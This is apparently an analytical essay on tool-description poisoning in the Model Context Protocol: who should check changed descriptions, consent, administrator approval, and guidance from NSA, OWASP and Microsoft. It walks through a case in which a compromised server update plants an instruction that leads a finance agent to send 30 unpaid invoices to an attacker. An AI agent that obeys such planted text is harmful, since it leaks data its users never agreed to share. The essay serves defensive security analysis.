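The SDK maintainers are right that a dishonest server can't be trusted to announce its own changes. But their alternative, having the host review calls, protects less than it seems to, because the model has already read the new description by then and some effects involve no call. Yao and colleagues found that many hosts don't ask anyone to review calls by default.

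LangChain replied to the first report that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". A library has good reason to pass descriptions on unchanged, because quietly rewriting them would make faults hard to trace. But it can also notify the application when a description has changed. The report about schema checks concerns whether arguments have the right form, which has little to do with consent.

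Microsoft could point to a published warning in its *Source code for autogen_ext.tools.mcp._workbench*, which tells developers to "Only connect to trusted MCP servers". (AutoGen is separate from AG2, the community-run offshoot that Shaikh and Montaruli tested.) deepset promised to explain the implications more clearly in its documentation. CrewAI, which makes another framework, warns developers more frankly that merely listing a malicious server's tools can compromise an agent, and tells them not to connect to servers they don't fully trust.

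The SDK maintainers assign responsibility for tool poisoning to the host, and Microsoft and deepset assign it to whoever connects the server, so Shaikh and Montaruli slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that no layer of the system takes responsibility. The five reports concerned development kits and frameworks, so the rejections don't show how the makers of finished clients such as Claude Desktop or Cursor would respond. They do show that a developer who builds a client with these libraries can't expect the libraries to check anything.

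### Is connecting a server a decision to trust it?

The case for treating connected servers as trusted compares them to installed software:

1. The person who connects a server chooses it, and can look into its publisher first.
2. A local server is a program on that person's machine, often with the same access as the client.
3. A program with that access can read files and run commands by itself, so its owner gains little from putting instructions in a description.
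4. Checking descriptions would therefore hardly protect anyone from a malicious owner.

On this view, the person who connects a server is responsible for choosing well, and a framework has no reason to check their choice. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives the same reason for not defending clients against malicious local servers, which have "arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

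This is a good argument about local servers with full access to the machine, but it doesn't apply to remote servers, which are common, or to local servers in a sandbox. The owner of a remote weather server can't open the user's files or mail directly, but may be able to use the tool description to get the agent to open them.

The opposing argument starts from how people obtain servers:

1. Servers reach users through packages, registry entries and configuration files that other people share.
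2. Most users can't judge them. They can't inspect a remote server's code, and they can't easily predict how a description will affect a model.
3. The owner, or someone who has broken into the owner's systems, can send new text at any time after the connection.
4. People agree only to what they know about or could reasonably expect.

Connecting a server therefore isn't agreement to every text it later sends. The same holds for software updates, which a defender of the trusted-server view might cite in reply. People accept unread updates to their browsers and phones all the time, but nobody would say they had agreed to one that stole their passwords.

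The argument leaves open who should do the checking. It could be the client, a registry or an employer. LangChain could accept every premise and still say that its library is the wrong place for the checks.

### A compromised update to a reputable server

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack that tests both views. A finance team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent uses a database of approved suppliers, an email connector and an outside company's server that checks bank details. The team's service owner reviews and approves the outside server without a separate security review.

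Later, an update to that server changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary users see. The new text includes, among what looks like formatting advice, an instruction for the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent sends the invoice summary along with the bank details, the server returns a believable answer, and the attacker keeps the data. The agent is normally allowed to take each of these steps. Microsoft says such techniques were used against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it doesn't identify any victims.

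This case is a problem for the trusted-server view. A more thorough review on the day of approval would have found nothing, because the harmful text didn't exist yet. Supporters of the view could require the team to review every update, but the team can do that only if it learns of the update and can delay it. Ordinary software often allows this, since a company can keep the old version until someone has checked the new one. Microsoft's guidance on tool poisoning for Azure customers, *MCP03*, recommends the same for tool servers, with tools pinned to specific, verified versions. A customer can't keep a remote server's old code, and the client can keep the old definition only if somebody has built that feature.

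The supply-chain view is right about consent. The team agreed to let an outside company check bank details, but nobody agreed to send it 30 invoices. Still, this doesn't mean the client should have asked the analyst about the new description. The analyst didn't choose the server and may not have known it existed. The service owner was much better placed to judge the change.

Suppose instead that the attacker had left the description alone and changed the server's code to copy the bank details. The agent would have sent only what the team had approved, and checking the description would not have helped. The team's main protection would have been its choice of supplier. Anyone who uses a server therefore has to trust it with the data it needs for its job, but that is a poor reason to let the server's text direct the agent to do anything else.

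### What each party can see and enforce

| Party | What it can see | What it can enforce | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol authors | The format of every message, but no live traffic | Requirements that developers must meet to claim conformance | Tell whether a client really asked the user |
| SDK and framework developers | Definitions and calls that pass through their code | Comparison with earlier definitions, rejection of duplicate names | Ask the user directly, unless the application provides a screen |
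| Client developers | Definitions, the conversation, proposed calls and past approvals | Withholding text from the model, prompts, limits on calls | See a remote server's code |
| Registries | What developers submit and publish | Refusal or labelling of a server for everyone | Control servers that users add by hand |
| Model developers | How their models respond to hostile text in tests | Training that makes a model less likely to obey such text | Know what a user approved, unless the client tells the model |
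| Employers | Which servers they have approved, and traffic on their own systems | Lists of permitted servers, network limits, required approvals | Know what each employee wants from a request |
| Users | What they want, and whatever the client shows them | Refusal, if the client asks | Judge text that no screen displays |

Only the client can compare a description with the last approved version, withhold it from the model and ask the user, who knows what the task is. The client's developer should therefore be mainly responsible for asking and checking, and other parties should make this easier.

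Frameworks could help a great deal with little effort. LangChain had 126 million downloads in a month, according to Shaikh and Montaruli, so one good default would reach many applications. Some frameworks already have part of what a client needs. Agno, for example, has an option to ask the user to confirm before a tool runs, but the user sees only the action, not the text that led to it.

Shaikh and Montaruli propose a protocol-level label to distinguish descriptions meant as plain prose from those meant as instructions. This seems unlikely to work, since a malicious server would choose the harmless label and most honest descriptions contain both prose and instructions. They also propose that clients pin descriptions and raise an alert when one changes. A firm requirement to do so would be more useful. The protocol couldn't force clients to comply, but buyers could ask whether a product did.

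The Model Context Protocol project hasn't settled the matter. The charter of its Security Interest Group lists changes to tools after approval as a topic for discussion, including whether to treat a changed tool as a new version, a reason to ask again or a security incident. The group examines such questions and passes them to the groups responsible for the relevant part of the protocol.

Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision has moved enforcement from the protocol to developers. Because the revision removed sessions, a company's security software must now inspect every request, not just the start of a session. Kale is persuasive about sessions and credentials, but less has changed for consent to tool descriptions, because the protocol never enforced it.

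Model developers have the largest measured effect on whether attacks succeed, but Shaikh and Montaruli note that no developer guarantees resistance by contract and that any model update could change it. A model that refuses a malicious instruction protects the user without asking them anything, which is valuable but doesn't establish what the user has agreed to.

### When an administrator decides for the user

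When an organisation manages the client or the accounts it connects to, an administrator decides for the user. In Microsoft's scenario, the service owner approved the server and the analyst only used the agent. Anthropic's zero-touch setup for organisations works similarly. A vendor may also leave the whole decision to the customer. UiPath, which sells automation software, tells customers that it secures its own platform and that they are responsible for any outside systems they connect.

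A company may decide who handles its own invoices, so it doesn't need each analyst's consent to send them to a supplier. The administrator gives the company's authorization, which isn't the analyst's informed consent, because the analyst may know nothing about the server and may not be free to refuse the agent. The company's authority over its invoices doesn't automatically extend to an employee's private messages or a customer's medical details.

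Administrators can do this job better than users because they can read tool definitions before anyone uses the tools, compare versions and question the supplier. One careful review then protects the whole staff. But an administrator who approves a server only by its name and reputation is no better informed than a user who clicks "Allow", and that approval exposes the whole staff.

It would make sense for administrators to approve servers, tool definitions and later changes, and for employees to approve actions that depend on what they are trying to do, such as sending a particular email to a particular person. In the invoice case, the agent searched the company's records with the analyst's permissions, so the analyst had an interest in knowing what it did with that access. The employer should at least tell staff which outside servers their agent uses and what data goes to each, so that they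 can keep private matters out of the conversation.

Central approval works only for servers the organisation knows about. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a list of risks from a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, includes "Shadow MCP Servers", which staff set up without approval for experiments or convenience. If official approval takes months, more staff will probably set up their own servers.

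### Guidance from NSA, OWASP and Microsoft

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes poor approval workflows. Some products can't record approvals, and a server an organisation already trusts can often gain new abilities or access to more data without anyone's approval. The NSA adds that users often don't know about such changes and "are not prompted for informed consent to accept the changes".

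Yet none of the paper's nine recommendations is to ask users again. The closest is to be cautious about automatic tool discovery unless the system also checks where the tools come from or whether it may use them. The rest cover measures such as sandboxes, signed messages, logs and searches for unauthorised servers. These are sensible precautions, but an organisation could adopt them and still leave its users unaware that a tool had changed.

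OWASP's entry on tool poisoning, MCP03, defines the risk as an adversary compromising tools, plugins or their outputs to manipulate a model. This covers hostile text in a tool's results as well as poisoned tool definitions. OWASP's definition doesn't mention approval, so it helps organisations name the problem more than it helps them decide whom to ask for approval.

Microsoft gives the most specific advice about tool descriptions. It tells organisations to treat them as system prompts and review changes to them just as strictly. It also recommends a named owner for every outside server and human approval for high-impact actions, such as sharing data outside the company. In its Azure guidance, Microsoft says that any change to a tool's description or behaviour should trigger a review, and that users often can't see the descriptions.

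| Recommendation | Who makes it | Does it concern consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Review changed descriptions | Microsoft | Yes, the organisation's approval |
| Permit only listed servers, and only the tools an agent needs | Microsoft | Yes, the administrator's approval |
| Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Microsoft | Yes, approval of single actions |
| Keep an inventory of servers and their versions | NSA | Indirectly, since nobody can review an unknown server |
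| Restrict outgoing network connections | NSA and Microsoft | No, it limits the damage |
| Keep detailed logs of tool calls | NSA and OWASP | No, though logs help establish afterwards what happened |

None of this guidance is binding in itself. NSA words its paper as recommendations, OWASP's list is still a beta version, and Microsoft is advising customers, partly on how to use its own products. An employer can impose any of it on staff through its settings, and a customer can write it into a supplier's contract. The MCP specification contains a few firm requirements, but they bind only developers who want to claim conformance.

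Microsoft's security researchers tell customers to review every changed description on critical agents, but in its response to Shaikh and Montaruli about AutoGen, Microsoft treats the server as trusted. The two positions are compatible, because a product can be free of faults and still need careful use. But customers who build an agent with AutoGen and want to follow the advice may have to write the check for changed descriptions themselves. Microsoft has published a design for such a check in its gateway specification. The check compares each tool's schema with an earlier version and grades how serious the change is, and the specification requires every component to refuse a request if something goes wrong.
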